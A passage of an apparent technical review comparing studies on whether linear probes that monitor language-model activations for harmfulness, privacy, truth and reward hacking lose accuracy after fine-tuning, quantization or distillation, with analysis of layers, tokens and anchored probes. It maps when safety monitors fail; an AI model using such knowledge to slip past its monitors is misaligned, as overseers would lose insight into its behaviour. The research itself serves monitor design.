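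Each combination would need several training seeds, because results vary between adapters and extra probes on the same adapter add little. The number needed can be roughly estimated from Duan's seed check, where three seeds had a range of 0.024. Three random draws from a bell curve span about 1.7 standard deviations on average, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.014 between adapters. With eight LoRA and eight QLoRA adapters, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.007, small enough to detect a true gap of 0.02 in most cases. That would take sixteen training runs for each model and type of training data, whereas Duan's comparison has one QLoRA adapter per model.

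## Which probes and layers are most affected?

In Duan's benchmark, privacy probes lost far more accuracy than probes for any other property. Studies differ on which layers are most affected.

The table shows results by property across all twelve updates, with 630 cells in each row. Recall is measured at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Monitored property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall | Big drops | Operational failures |
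|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.8477 | −0.0886 | −0.1377 | 57.14% | 28.41% |
| Harmfulness | 0.9457 | −0.0240 | −0.0867 | 35.87% | 4.29% |
| High-stakes | 0.9827 | −0.0142 | −0.0694 | 20.95% | 3.97% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.9928 | −0.0052 | −0.0167 | 7.94% | 0% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells in each row come from quantization, which rarely harms a probe. Privacy probes had 360 big drops. Even if all 16 of the big drops under quantization were among them, the other 344 came from 420 adapter cells, a rate of 82%. The same calculation gives 50–54% for harmfulness, 8–12% for refusal-compliance and 31% for high-stakes, which had none of the 16. Adding an adapter like Duan's beneath a privacy probe is therefore likely to cause a big drop at most layers.

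The ranking depends on the measure. At a false-positive rate of 1%, high-stakes probes lost the most recall (a median of 11.7 percentage points), followed by harmfulness (10.0), privacy (6.7) and refusal-compliance (3.3). Privacy probes probably had little recall to lose at such a strict threshold. If scores are normally distributed with the same spread for positives and negatives, a probe with an AUC of 0.8477 finds only about 19% of positives at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 42% at 5%.

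### Why privacy probes lose the most

Duan offers two explanations. First, the feature is narrow, because the privacy task depends on whether otherwise similar text contains specific personal details. Duan suggests that a model may represent such details along directions in which activations vary little, so that fine-tuning displaces them more easily than a broad distinction like harmfulness. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates, the privacy adapter and its merged copy, came from training on the privacy material itself.

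The second explanation can't be the main one, because the two privacy updates cover only 120 of the 420 adapter cells. Even if all 120 had a big drop, at least 224 (75%) of the other 300 must have had one too, after adapters that trained on general instructions or safety. That rate is still well above the highest possible rate for harmfulness probes across all adapters. In Duan's repair experiment, privacy probes also lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC after each of three updates, only one of which was the privacy adapter, so training on personal data can have added only about 0.02 to an already large loss.

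This check doesn't rule out the narrow-feature explanation, but Duan didn't measure how much activations vary along the relevant directions. Das and Fioretto's preprint *NeuroFilter* (2026) offers some indirect support. It studies a related property, whether a request to an AI agent would violate someone's privacy in the context where it is made, and finds that the direction separating violating requests from acceptable ones differs between contexts. This fits the idea that privacy has no single broad axis, but it doesn't show that fine-tuning moves narrower axes more easily.

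Das and Fioretto also applied probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B to its instruction-tuned version, and accuracy fell at most layers, according to Shire and Kim. When Shire and Kim tested a harmfulness probe on the same two models, its AUC rose slightly, from 0.9093 to 0.9133. The contrast suggests that privacy-related probes may be unusually fragile outside Duan's benchmark as well. The evidence is weak because accuracy at a fixed cutoff can fall even when AUC does not, and Shire and Kim's AUC figures come from the one layer they selected.

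A third explanation is that privacy probes were worse to begin with. Their median AUC was 0.148 above the 0.70 threshold for operational failure, while the medians for the other three were 0.246 to 0.293 above it.

A low starting point also makes big drops more likely, for a less obvious reason. AUC is compressed near 1, so a probe that separates two groups very well can lose much of that separation before its AUC falls by 0.05. Let d′ be the distance between the average scores of positive and negative prompts, measured in standard deviations. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, then

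AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Applying this to the medians in the table above gives the share of d′ that a typical probe would have to lose for a big drop, and the share that corresponds to its median change in AUC.

| Monitored property | Loss of d′ needed for a big drop | Loss of d′ at the median |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 19% | 31% |
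| Harmfulness | 22% | 12% |
| High-stakes | 29% | 12% |
| Refusal-compliance | 35% | 8% |

These figures are rough, because real scores may not follow a normal curve and the medians may come from different cells. Still, harmfulness, high-stakes and refusal-compliance probes lost fairly similar shares of their separation, so much of the difference in how often they had big drops comes from their starting points. Privacy probes are the exception, because they lost about two and a half times as much separation as harmfulness probes, in addition to needing a smaller loss than the others to cross the cutoff.

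### Does it matter what the adapter trained on?

Harmfulness probes lost accuracy mainly after safety training, so the type of fine-tuning seems to matter a good deal for them. One would expect this if training a model to handle dangerous requests differently also changes how it represents them. Duan's repair experiment had 54 cells for each property, spread over the same three updates, and half of the harmfulness cells needed repair.

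Refusal-compliance probes are an exception to this pattern. Only 9 of their 54 cells needed repair, and their median change was between −0.001 and −0.010, even though the safety adapters were trained specifically to make the model refuse. Duan concludes that retraining a behaviour does not necessarily make its probe stale.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The refusal-compliance probe's labels describe the prompt, not whether the model refuses, so it is a second harmfulness probe with a different set of prompts. A probe trained to predict whether the model will refuse could behave quite differently after refusal training. The refusal-compliance probe may also have held up partly because its starting AUC was nearly perfect, and its test set of about 135 prompts is the smallest of the four.

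Duan's result did not recur when Bakker and Louizos trained ordinary probes on the same dataset. The two studies used different training examples and partly different models, and neither shows which difference matters. Duan's ranking is good evidence that privacy probes are fragile in Duan's setup, but it is not a good reason to skip checks on an XSTest probe.

### Is there a safe depth?

Duan found that the drop in probe AUC did not grow steadily with depth, even though activations at later layers include the altered outputs of more adapted layers. LoRA and merged LoRA lowered AUC at most of the six layers tested, and QLoRA lowered it most around the middle of the network. Quantization had little effect at any depth.

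The peak in the middle may come from the QLoRA adapter's safety data rather than from QLoRA itself. If safety training mostly affects the middle layers, the effect would be clear in the QLoRA curve but partly hidden in the LoRA average, which covers three kinds of training data.

The middle of the network looks much safer in Shire and Kim's work. For every model they compared, the layer with the best AUC before the update was between layers 12 and 18, roughly 38% to 64% of the way through the network, and AUC there hardly changed. They also tested every second layer in ten of their comparisons, nearly all of them between a pretrained model and its instruction-tuned version. Away from the selected layer, AUC fell by as much as 0.1057, but in eight of the ten comparisons even the worst layer lost less than 0.05. The larger losses were confined to a few places, and choosing the layer by AUC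 happened to avoid them.

Shire and Kim also trained LoRA adapters on one model, Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers. They identified the worst layer differently here, by how far the false-positive rate at a frozen threshold rose above its target. The table gives the worst layer after each of three lengths of training.

| Training data | 25 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 10 | 14 | 14 |
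| HH-harmless (safety) | 14 | 24 | 30 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (safety) | 18 | 32 | 30 |

The most affected layer was in the first half of the network or just past the midpoint after short training, and near the top after longer safety training. Each dataset had one training run with a single seed, so the exact layers may differ in another run. But if the most affected layer can move this far within a single training recipe, a rule based on depth alone is unlikely to hold across models.

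*Represented but misread* (2026), a preprint, tested probes for the authorship of newspaper and textbook passages by moving them from base models to the final post-trained versions. The probes held up well, losing at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth when averaged over models. The largest single loss, 0.54, was in yet another location, the top layers of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. For a probe that starts with a d′ of 2, a loss of 0.15 would lower AUC from 0.921 to 0.905, and a loss of 0.54 would lower it to 0.849.

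The most affected layers follow no consistent depth pattern across these studies. The worst results come from the middle layers after QLoRA, the top layers of OLMo 2, and anywhere from layer 10 to layer 32 in a single Mistral model. The studies cover different properties and updates, and the Mistral runs also use a different measure of damage, so depth could still predict damage for one model and one kind of training. Until someone shows this, the probe at each layer still needs to be measured directly.

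### Which token the probe reads

The pattern is clearer for position in the text. Probes seem more fragile near the point where the model produces its answer than within the prompt.

One sign of this is Duan's 12-cell check, in which probes lost more AUC on responses than at the end of the prompt. *Represented but misread* compares the end of the prompt with earlier tokens inside the text. The small losses of d′ described above all come from those earlier tokens. At the last position before the answer, even probes trained and tested on the same version of the model did worse after post-training in four of six model families, on at least one set of texts. In the upper third of the network, d′ fell by 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries and by 0.38 for Qwen3.

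In the second result, the information had become harder for a linear probe to read at that position. This isn't staleness in the usual sense, because the probe for the post-trained model was trained on that model. Refitting would not restore the original accuracy there, but probing the text's own tokens might.

One comparison by Shire and Kim points the same way. When they averaged activations over the user's message, a harmfulness probe's AUC rose from 0.9730 to 0.9760 between the base version of OLMo-2 and its first instruction-tuned version. When they read only the last position, AUC fell by 0.0478, just short of a big drop. But they also selected the layer and weight penalty afresh for the last-position probe, and the instruction-tuned model received its input in a chat template, so its last token differed from the base model's.

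Token position might also help explain why privacy probes do badly. A phone number can appear anywhere in a passage, but Duan's probe reads only the final token. It can detect the number only if the model carries information about it forward to that token, which may be unlikely unless the number affects the model's answer. This would explain both the low starting AUC and the sensitivity to fine-tuning. The explanation is untested, but it would be easy to test by repeating the experiment with activations averaged over the whole passage.

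### Would a more flexible probe hold up better?

A linear probe computes one weighted sum, but a network with one hidden layer computes many, applies a nonlinear function to each, and combines the results. This lets it draw a curved boundary between the two groups.

Shire and Kim trained a linear probe and a neural-network probe on the same activations in nine comparisons. The network's extra flexibility neither protected it nor made it noticeably worse in these comparisons. Its AUC rose or fell by at most 0.0079, and the linear probe's by at most 0.0058. At a frozen threshold, the false-positive rate at least doubled in seven comparisons for the network and eight for the linear probe. The factors by which the two probes' false-positive rates changed were always within 1.5 times of each other.

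This leaves the question about AUC mostly open, because the linear probe had lost almost no AUC. Testing whether a neural-network probe avoids the losses Duan measured would require training one on the layers and properties where linear probes fail. There is no obvious reason to expect it to avoid them, since it uses the same activations as a linear probe and learns its boundary from the same original model.

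The strength of the weight penalty may matter more than the shape of the boundary. Shire and Kim tested several penalties on held-out prompts and chose one several hundred times stronger than the default in scikit-learn, the software they used. With the default, the largest loss of AUC at any layer was 0.1565 instead of 0.1057. A weaker penalty lets a probe put large weights on small differences between coordinates, which an update can easily disturb. The AUC comparison covers only the worst layer under each setting, so it doesn't show how much a stronger penalty would help a typical probe. A stronger penalty is still an easy precaution, since the developer has to choose some penalty anyway.

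### Anchored probes

Bakker and Louizos changed the input to the probe instead of the probe itself. Their anchored probes describe a prompt by how close its activation is to those of a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. The construction has four steps:

1. Choose k anchors from the training data, for instance 300.
2. Run each anchor through the original model and store its activation.
3. For a new prompt, compute the angle between its activation u and each stored anchor activation v, which is arccos(u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)), where ‖u‖ is the length of u.
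4. Use the resulting list of k angles, in place of the activation, as the input to a linear probe.

The single-layer version takes its activations from one layer. The all-layer version joins the activations from every layer into one long vector, then computes the angles between these long vectors. It still produces only k numbers per prompt, however many layers the model has. In the experiment on model updates, Bakker and Louizos joined only the six layers that Duan had used.

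Anchored probes were originally meant to be moved between models, including models of different widths. Every model can process the same anchors, so a probe trained on one model's angles can take another's as input. Linear probes on ordinary coordinates performed at chance on trivia questions when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, even though both models have 4,096 coordinates, while anchored probes transferred well. For detecting unsafe completions on BeaverTails prompts, anchored probes averaged an AUC of 0.949 on the model they were trained on and 0.864 when moved to another model in the same pool. Anchored probes can also fail to transfer. One that predicts whether a maths solution will be correct fell to 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, although a probe trained directly on that model reached 0.787.

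The figures below show how much AUC each kind of probe loses on the same model after LoRA or QLoRA fine-tuning, averaged over the four combinations of update type and number of refusal examples. In the rows marked "re-encoded", the anchors also went through the updated model, and the new activations replaced the stored ones.

| Probe | Loss on Qwen2.5-3B | Loss on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear probe, one layer | 0.092 | 0.060 |
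| Anchored, one layer | 0.063 | 0.084 |
| Anchored, one layer, re-encoded | 0.053 | 0.045 |
| Anchored, six layers | 0.036 | 0.005 |
| Anchored, six layers, re-encoded | 0.047 | 0.008 |

With stored anchors, the six-layer version lost less than the ordinary probe in all eight settings, and its average loss stayed below 0.05. The single-layer version reduced the loss on the 3B model but increased it on the 7B model, where it lost 0.130 after one kind of update. The six-layer version also removed nearly all of the loss from quantization on the 3B model, leaving 0.003.

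Measuring angles to anchors protects a probe from some changes that would cause errors in an ordinary probe, but not from a rotation of the activations unless the anchors are re-encoded. Suppose a model of width two has anchors at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt's activation is (1, 1), at 45° to both. If an update doubles the activation to (2, 2), both angles stay at 45°. If the update instead rotates all activations by 30°, the prompt ends up at 75° to one stored anchor and 15° to the other, so the probe receives different numbers. Re-encoding the anchors would rotate them too and bring both angles back to 45°.

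Re-encoding the anchors helped the single-layer probes on the 7B model and most of those on the 3B model, as it should if shared rotations caused most of the loss. But the six-layer probes, which performed best, did slightly worse on average with re-encoded anchors, so cancelling a shared rotation can't be what made them robust.

A simpler explanation is that joining layers dilutes local damage. The cosine of the angle between two joined vectors is

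(u₁ · v₁ + u₂ · v₂ + … + u₆ · v₆) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the two activations at the i-th layer, and u and v are the joined vectors. Each layer contributes one term, and layers with longer activations count for more. If an update disturbs only one layer, the other five keep most of the angle where it was. This fits the quantization result on the 3B model, where the damage to ordinary probes was concentrated in a single layer.

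Part of the six-layer probe's advantage on the 3B model also comes from its higher starting AUC, which was 0.993 compared with an average of 0.938 for the single-layer anchored probe. Converted to d′, their average losses were roughly 30% of the separation for the six-layer probe and 25% for the single-layer one. By that measure the six-layer probe was no more resistant to the update. It ended with a much better AUC, about 0.957 compared with 0.875, because it started with more separation. On the 7B model, the six-layer probe was more resistant by the same measure, losing about 10% of its separation compared with 37% for the single-layer probe.

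The six-layer probe also did worse when Bakker and Louizos used the cosine instead of the angle, with its average loss on the 3B model rising from 0.036 to 0.068. A cosine and its angle contain the same information but space it differently. Near a cosine of 0.99, a small change in the cosine changes the angle about seven times as much as it would near zero. This minor design change nearly doubled the loss, which suggests that the benefit may depend on details that would need tuning for another model.

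Bakker and Louizos don't report an ordinary linear probe trained on the same six joined layers in this experiment, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from the anchors and how much from using more layers. If such a probe did as well as the anchored one, a developer could get the same benefit by reading more layers, without storing anchors. Bakker and Louizos also tested updates only with XSTest prompts, so we don't know whether either design would help a privacy probe.

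## Why do some studies find almost no loss after larger updates?

Duan's adapters lowered the AUC of many frozen probes by 0.05 or more. In an unreviewed preprint from October 2026, Tsatsos tested frozen probes after much heavier training and found almost no loss, though one would expect heavier training to do more damage. The studies differ in many ways, but the monitored property and the token whose activation the probe uses best explain the conflict. The amount of probe training data, the weight penalty and the choice of layer explain less than they first seem to.

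### From base models to their successors

Tsatsos started from four base models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. For each one, its developer made a chat model by instruction tuning, and the AI company DeepSeek made a reasoning model by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The chat and reasoning models keep the base model's architecture and split prompts into the same tokens, so a probe trained on the base model runs on both.

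Tsatsos trained the probes to detect harmful requests using XSTest, the 450-prompt dataset that Duan used for refusal-compliance probes, and sorted its prompts into eight groups. Each group contains one or two kinds of safe prompt and the unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For each group, Tsatsos trained a probe on the other seven and tested it on the one left out, so the probe was always tested on a kind of prompt absent from its training data. This probably helps explain why the base-model AUCs are only 0.88 to 0.93, while Duan's median on the same dataset was 0.99.

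For a second test, Tsatsos trained one probe per base model on all of XSTest and applied it to OR-Bench, a public benchmark from other authors. Each probe had to separate 655 toxic prompts from 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful.

The table shows how the frozen probe's AUC changed on each successor. The "below refit" column shows how far its AUC fell below that of a probe refit on the same successor.

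| Base model | Successor | XSTest AUC before | Change on XSTest | Below refit on XSTest | Change on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | distilled | 0.878 | −0.003 | 0.006 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | instruction-tuned | 0.878 | −0.006 | 0.027 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled | 0.908 | −0.011 | 0.033 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction-tuned | 0.908 | +0.017 | 0.023 | +0.024 |
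| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled | 0.899 | +0.003 | 0.020 | +0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | instruction-tuned | 0.899 | +0.027 | 0.025 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled | 0.931 | +0.010 | 0.016 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | instruction-tuned | 0.931 | +0.006 | 0.010 | +0.011 |

AUC rose in eleven of the sixteen comparisons and fell by at most 0.015 in the rest, even though the direction that separates unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°.

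### How firm is the result?

The XSTest figures are less certain than they look. For the distilled Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 95% interval runs from −0.045 to +0.039, and Tsatsos warns that all the XSTest intervals are too narrow. The formula behind them treats the eight test results as independent, but any two of the eight probes share six of their seven training groups. If ρ is the correlation between any two results, the correct interval is wider by a factor of

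√((1 + 7ρ)/(1 − ρ))

A single dataset is not enough to estimate ρ. A modest value of 0.2 would make the interval 1.7 times as wide and move its lower end to about −0.076, beyond Duan's cutoff for a big drop. Tsatsos therefore claims that the observed accuracy is similar, not that equivalence has been proven.

The limits are tighter on OR-Bench, where Tsatsos computed the intervals by resampling independent prompts. None of the eight intervals extends below −0.026. But three of the four probes started with an AUC under 0.75 on OR-Bench, so Duan's eligibility rule would have excluded them as too weak to be worth monitoring.

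A probe might also survive an update because it mostly detects the wording of a prompt, in which case it will keep working as long as the model still represents the words. To check this, Tsatsos trained a text-only classifier on counts of short character sequences. On XSTest it reached an AUC of 0.728, while the frozen probes scored 0.872 to 0.942 on the successors, so they were detecting something that the character counts missed. On OR-Bench the text classifier reached 0.640 and the Llama base-model probe only 0.669, with overlapping intervals, so that probe's stability on OR-Bench is weak evidence that anything subtler than wording survived.

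The refit column shows a small loss that the before-and-after comparison does not show. A refit probe beat the frozen one in all eight XSTest comparisons. The successor models separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly than their base models do, which offsets what the frozen probe loses by being out of date. The gap between the refit and frozen probes is larger in some OR-Bench comparisons. After instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, the frozen probe improved from 0.702 to 0.755, but a refit probe reached 0.815.

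Duan's adapters seem to have brought no such improvement. In the 42 cells where Duan refit the probes, the refit probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, which brought them close to but not above their original level. This difference explains only part of the conflict, because even against the refit probes, Tsatsos's largest shortfall on XSTest is 0.033, slightly less than the median loss in Duan's LoRA cells.

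### Do other studies agree?

Shire and Kim found the same stability with different models and more probe training data. They ran 18 tests on 16 pairs of public checkpoints, including new versions of already released models, and no AUC moved by more than 0.0058. (The false-positive rate at a frozen threshold changed far more in some of these tests.)

They also summarise two anonymous submissions, which are known here only through that summary. One moved probes between the training stages of two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and found that the ranking of prompts was preserved. Thresholds drifted less when the update started from a model that had already been post-trained. If AUC behaved the same way, Duan's probes should have lost less AUC than Tsatsos's, since both of Duan's models were finished chat models. The other submission followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3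 7B and Qwen3-4B and found that most of the gap between frozen and refit probes appeared after the supervised stage. The summary gives no AUC values for either submission.

An earlier study, *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025), had more mixed results. It trained probes to predict a base model's numerical answers to questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as how common substance abuse is in a given occupation. It then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned versions of two Gemma-2 models and Yi-6B, and compared the predictions with the answers those models gave when jailbroken. Probes for facts about countries transferred well, but many probes for political figures and invented names did much worse.

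Tsatsos says these probes "often" transfer, but Shrivastava and Holtzman write "sometimes". The probes' failures are also hard to interpret. The chat model may have given different answers from the base model, so a probe that accurately read the old answer would be marked wrong. Many of the probes that transferred badly also performed poorly when trained directly on the chat model.

### Probes for truth after LoRA

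Two studies of truth probes are closer to Duan's because their updates are LoRA adapters on finished chat models. A truth probe is a linear probe trained to separate true statements from false ones.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as historical figures, using 300 example answers for each figure. For the Darwin model, they scored 14,400 statements with both the original probe and a probe retrained on the fine-tuned model. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.99, so retraining hardly changed the order of the statements.

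This shows that LoRA can leave a probe's scores nearly where refitting would put them, but not that the scores were accurate. Sturgeon and colleagues made the comparison at layer 30, where a probe trained on plain text dropped to chance when they put the statements into a chat template, even in the original model. At layer 56, the same kind of probe still reached an AUC of 0.92. A heavier form of character training turned the probe's direction much further, to a cosine of 0.40 with the original at layer 56, but Sturgeon and colleagues don't give the frozen probe's AUC after that training.

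Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, found a large loss in one model and almost none in another. They fine-tuned chat models on synthetic documents about things that don't exist, such as an invented AI company, and then applied frozen truth probes to statements about which people, places and companies are real. AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, but only from 0.84 to 0.82 on Llama-3.3-70B. Both drops are averages over four adapters.

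The probe on Qwen3-14B may have lost AUC because the model's beliefs changed, rather than because the probe went stale. After the training, the model also gave much higher probabilities that other invented names were real when asked directly. A probe that accurately tracked these new beliefs would disagree with the true labels and lose AUC. But changed beliefs can't be the whole explanation, because the 70B model became similarly prone to treating invented names as real while its probe barely lost accuracy.

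Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a related kind of reuse with a monitor that detects reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its answers are graded. They trained the monitor on two LoRA adapters, one fine-tuned on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking, and applied it unchanged to adapters trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Its F1 score there was 0.760 to 0.946, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hacking that the monitor detects.

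On one of the three models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the monitor did better on every mixture than on the pure reward-hacking adapter it had been trained on. But F1 rises when positives are common, and the mixtures may differ in how often the model hacks. The monitor had also been trained on activations from both extremes of the range the mixtures cover. The result suggests that training a probe on several adapters may help it work on similar ones, but it doesn't show that a probe trained on an unadapted model would still work after fine-tuning.

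### The set-ups side by side

The next table leaves out Wilhelm and colleagues, because they never froze a monitor on an unadapted model, and the two anonymous submissions.

| | Duan | Tsatsos | Shire and Kim | Shrivastava and Holtzman | Sturgeon and colleagues | Nutter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update | LoRA, QLoRA, quantization | distillation, instruction tuning | public releases and post-training steps | instruction tuning | LoRA on role-play | LoRA on synthetic documents |
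| Property | four, including privacy | harmful requests | harmful requests | numerical answers | truth | truth |
| Training examples | up to 595 | 375–400 on XSTest, 450 for OR-Bench | 3,200 | varies by subject | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Regularisation | not stated | default (C = 1) | several hundred times the default | tuned for each probe | strong (C = 0.01) | strong (C = 0.01) |
| Tokens averaged | last one only | last eight | whole prompt or user's message | last one only | last one only | last one only |
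| Layer choice | six fixed layers | best before the update | best before the update | best layer | chosen on the original model | many layers in the upper 60% |
| Prompt format | chat | raw text | raw text or a user's message | plain sentence | raw text in training, then chat | raw text in training |
| Result | median AUC change −0.037 (LoRA), −0.057 (QLoRA) | −0.015 to +0.053 | at most 0.0058 either way | many transfer, some fail | scores nearly match a retrained probe | −0.19 and −0.02 |

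In scikit-learn, a smaller C means a stronger weight penalty. Duan's 595 examples are 85% of a 700-prompt training set. The same calculation gives about 270 examples for XSTest, which is smaller.

### More data, a stronger penalty or a better layer?

Shire and Kim's probes had three advantages over Duan's: at least five times as many training prompts, a strong penalty chosen on held-out data, and the layer with the best AUC. Any of these could make a probe less sensitive to updates. When there are fewer training prompts than coordinates, many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and some of them depend on small details that an update can easily disturb.

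Tsatsos's probes had hardly any of these advantages. Tsatsos trained them on fewer prompts than Duan used for most properties, in models at least as wide, and with the default penalty. They still held up, so probes can hold up without a large training set or a strong penalty. If at least part of the loss on Qwen3-14B came from staleness, it suggests that a strong penalty isn't enough to prevent such losses.

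Layer selection can't explain much of Tsatsos's result. When Tsatsos used one fixed layer per family, the changes on XSTest for the distilled models ranged from −0.019 to +0.011. (The preprint's text gives −0.013 as the lower end, but its table lists −0.019 for Llama.) Tsatsos also checked every layer of all four base models, and the largest average loss at any layer was 0.030. If damage at unselected layers were as common as in Duan's grid, it should have appeared in these checks.

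This check used a simpler classifier than the main experiment. The classifier scores each prompt along the line between the average safe and unsafe activations, which may be less fragile than logistic regression. Shire and Kim's survey of layers doesn't have this limitation, and it also found only a few large losses away from the best layer. Choosing a good layer probably avoids some large losses, but it is unlikely to reduce the rate of big drops from 43% to zero.

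### The property explains a large part

Privacy probes account for nearly half of Duan's big drops, and neither Tsatsos nor Shire and Kim tested one in these comparisons. Leaving them out lowers the rate of big drops across Duan's adapter cells from 45% to about 32%. On XSTest alone, the dataset Duan and Tsatsos share, the rate is 8–12%, so their results there mostly agree.

Two problems remain. The first is that a third of the adapter cells for Duan's non-privacy probes still had a big drop, including at least half of the harmfulness cells. Shire and Kim monitored a property close to harmfulness without any comparable loss.

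The second case is XSTest itself. Bakker and Louizos's probes for this dataset lost 0.048 to 0.081 on average on Qwen2.5-7B after fine-tuning on at most 512 refusals. Tsatsos's probe for the 7B Qwen model lost 0.003 after 800,000 distillation samples. Both studies probed the same property on the same dataset in closely related models, so the gap must have another cause.

### One token or several

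Averaging over tokens could reduce the loss in a way that is easy to calculate. Suppose an update changes the score of prompt x by c + e(x), where c is the same for every prompt and e(x) varies. Only the varying part can change AUC. If it is unrelated to the label, it acts as extra noise. If this noise has standard deviation τ at each token, and any two tokens have correlation r, then averaging m tokens reduces it to

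τ√((1 + (m − 1)r)/m)

Suppose a probe has an AUC of 0.95, its scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and τ is 0.9. If the probe reads one token, the update lowers its AUC to 0.89. If it averages over eight tokens, AUC falls only to 0.94 when the noise at different tokens is independent, and to 0.91 when the correlation is 0.5. The example assumes that averaging changes nothing else, but it shows that the same update can cause a big drop for one probe and not for another.

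The closest test is Shire and Kim's OLMo-2 comparison, where AUC held up for the probe on averaged activations but fell for the probe on the last position. The two probes also differed in layer and penalty.

Averaging across tokens can't be essential, since some of Shrivastava and Holtzman's probes transferred well with a single token. But those probes used the last token of an ordinary sentence, while Duan's used the last token before the model's answer, where probes seem more fragile. The position of the token may therefore matter more than the number of tokens.

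### Was the larger update larger for the probe?

Tsatsos gave every model raw text, including the chat models, which normally receive prompts inside a template. Instruction tuning mostly teaches a model how to behave within that template. On raw text, a chat model may behave more like its base model, and the activations a frozen probe reads would then change less than they would in normal use. Tsatsos lists this among the study's limitations. The missing template is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Shire and Kim's second phase used activations from user messages and AUC still hardly changed.

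The amount of training is also a poor measure of how far activations move. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested checkpoints that other researchers had trained from these base models by reinforcement learning. The average cosine between a prompt's activations before and after that training was at least 0.9998, and AUC changed by at most 0.002. For the distilled models, the average cosine was between 0.79 and 0.96, so distillation changed the activations considerably.

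Duan reports no comparable cosines for the adapters. An adapter is small, but if all its training examples are about safety, it may move the activations a safety probe relies on further than distillation does. Measuring the cosines for Duan's adapters would show whether Tsatsos's update is really the larger one.

No study has varied the property, token, layer, penalty, amount of probe data and prompt format one at a time under the same update. The gap on XSTest between Bakker and Louizos's 7B model and Tsatsos's is the best place to start, because the two results share a dataset and a model family. Averaging the last eight tokens on Bakker and Louizos's fine-tuned models, with everything else fixed, would show how much of their loss comes from relying on a single token.

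## Why does adaptation make a probe stale?

A frozen probe goes stale when an update moves the activations for positive and negative prompts differently along the one direction the probe reads. The information usually remains in the activations, and refitting the probe can recover some or most of it. Researchers can describe how the activations move fairly well, but they can't yet trace the movement to particular weights in an adapter.

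### Only movement along the probe's direction counts

Suppose an update adds δ to a prompt's activation. The frozen standardisation divides each coordinate of δ by σᵢ, that coordinate's standard deviation over the original training prompts, and the result is d. The old score was w · z(x) + b and the new one is w · (z(x) + d) + b, so the score changes by

w · d = w₁δ₁/σ₁ + w₂δ₂/σ₂ + …

A large movement can have little effect on this sum. In a model of width 3,584, a movement d in a random direction typically has only about 1/√3,584, or one sixtieth, of its length along w. An update could therefore move activations a long way with little effect on the probe, if the movement were unrelated to the monitored property. Fine-tuning on refusals probably doesn't meet that condition, because it trains the model to treat harmful requests differently from harmless ones.

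Dividing by σᵢ can also magnify a small shift. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.05 to d in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 2, but it adds 2 in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.05. This may be why privacy probes are fragile, if Duan is right that personal details lie along directions in which activations vary little.

What happens to AUC depends on how the movement differs between prompts. Let g be the gap between the average scores of positive and negative prompts before the update, m₁ and m₀ the average movements d of the two groups, and q the standard deviation of scores within each group afterwards. The separation d′ (a standard symbol, unrelated to the movement d) is then

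d′ = (g + w · (m₁ − m₀)) / q

The table applies this to a probe with an initial AUC of 0.95, assuming normally distributed scores, so that AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

| Effect of the update on the scores | Gap between averages | Spread within each group | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.33 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Adds 1 to every score | 2.33 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Stretches all scores by 25% | 2.91 | 1.25 | 0.95 |
| Widens each group by 25% around its average | 2.33 | 1.25 | 0.91 |
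| Rotates the separating direction by 30° | 2.01 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Rotates the separating direction by 60° | 1.16 | 1 | 0.79 |

An update that shifts every prompt's score by the same amount never changes the ranking, though it can push many benign prompts over a fixed threshold. A wider spread of scores within each class lowers AUC only if the gap between the classes' average scores doesn't grow with it. This can happen when an update moves similar prompts by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their labels. If the direction that separates the classes rotates away from the probe's direction, the gap shrinks. A real update can do all three at once.

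### Why low rank offers little protection

A rank-16 adapter can change its own matrix in at most 16 directions, but the changes from many adapted matrices combine across layers. Shire and Kim, for example, adapted both the attention and feed-forward matrices of Mistral-7B.

Let h be the activation entering a block of the original model, h′ the activation entering the same block after the update, and f and f′ what the old and new versions of the block add to the stream. The movement after the block is

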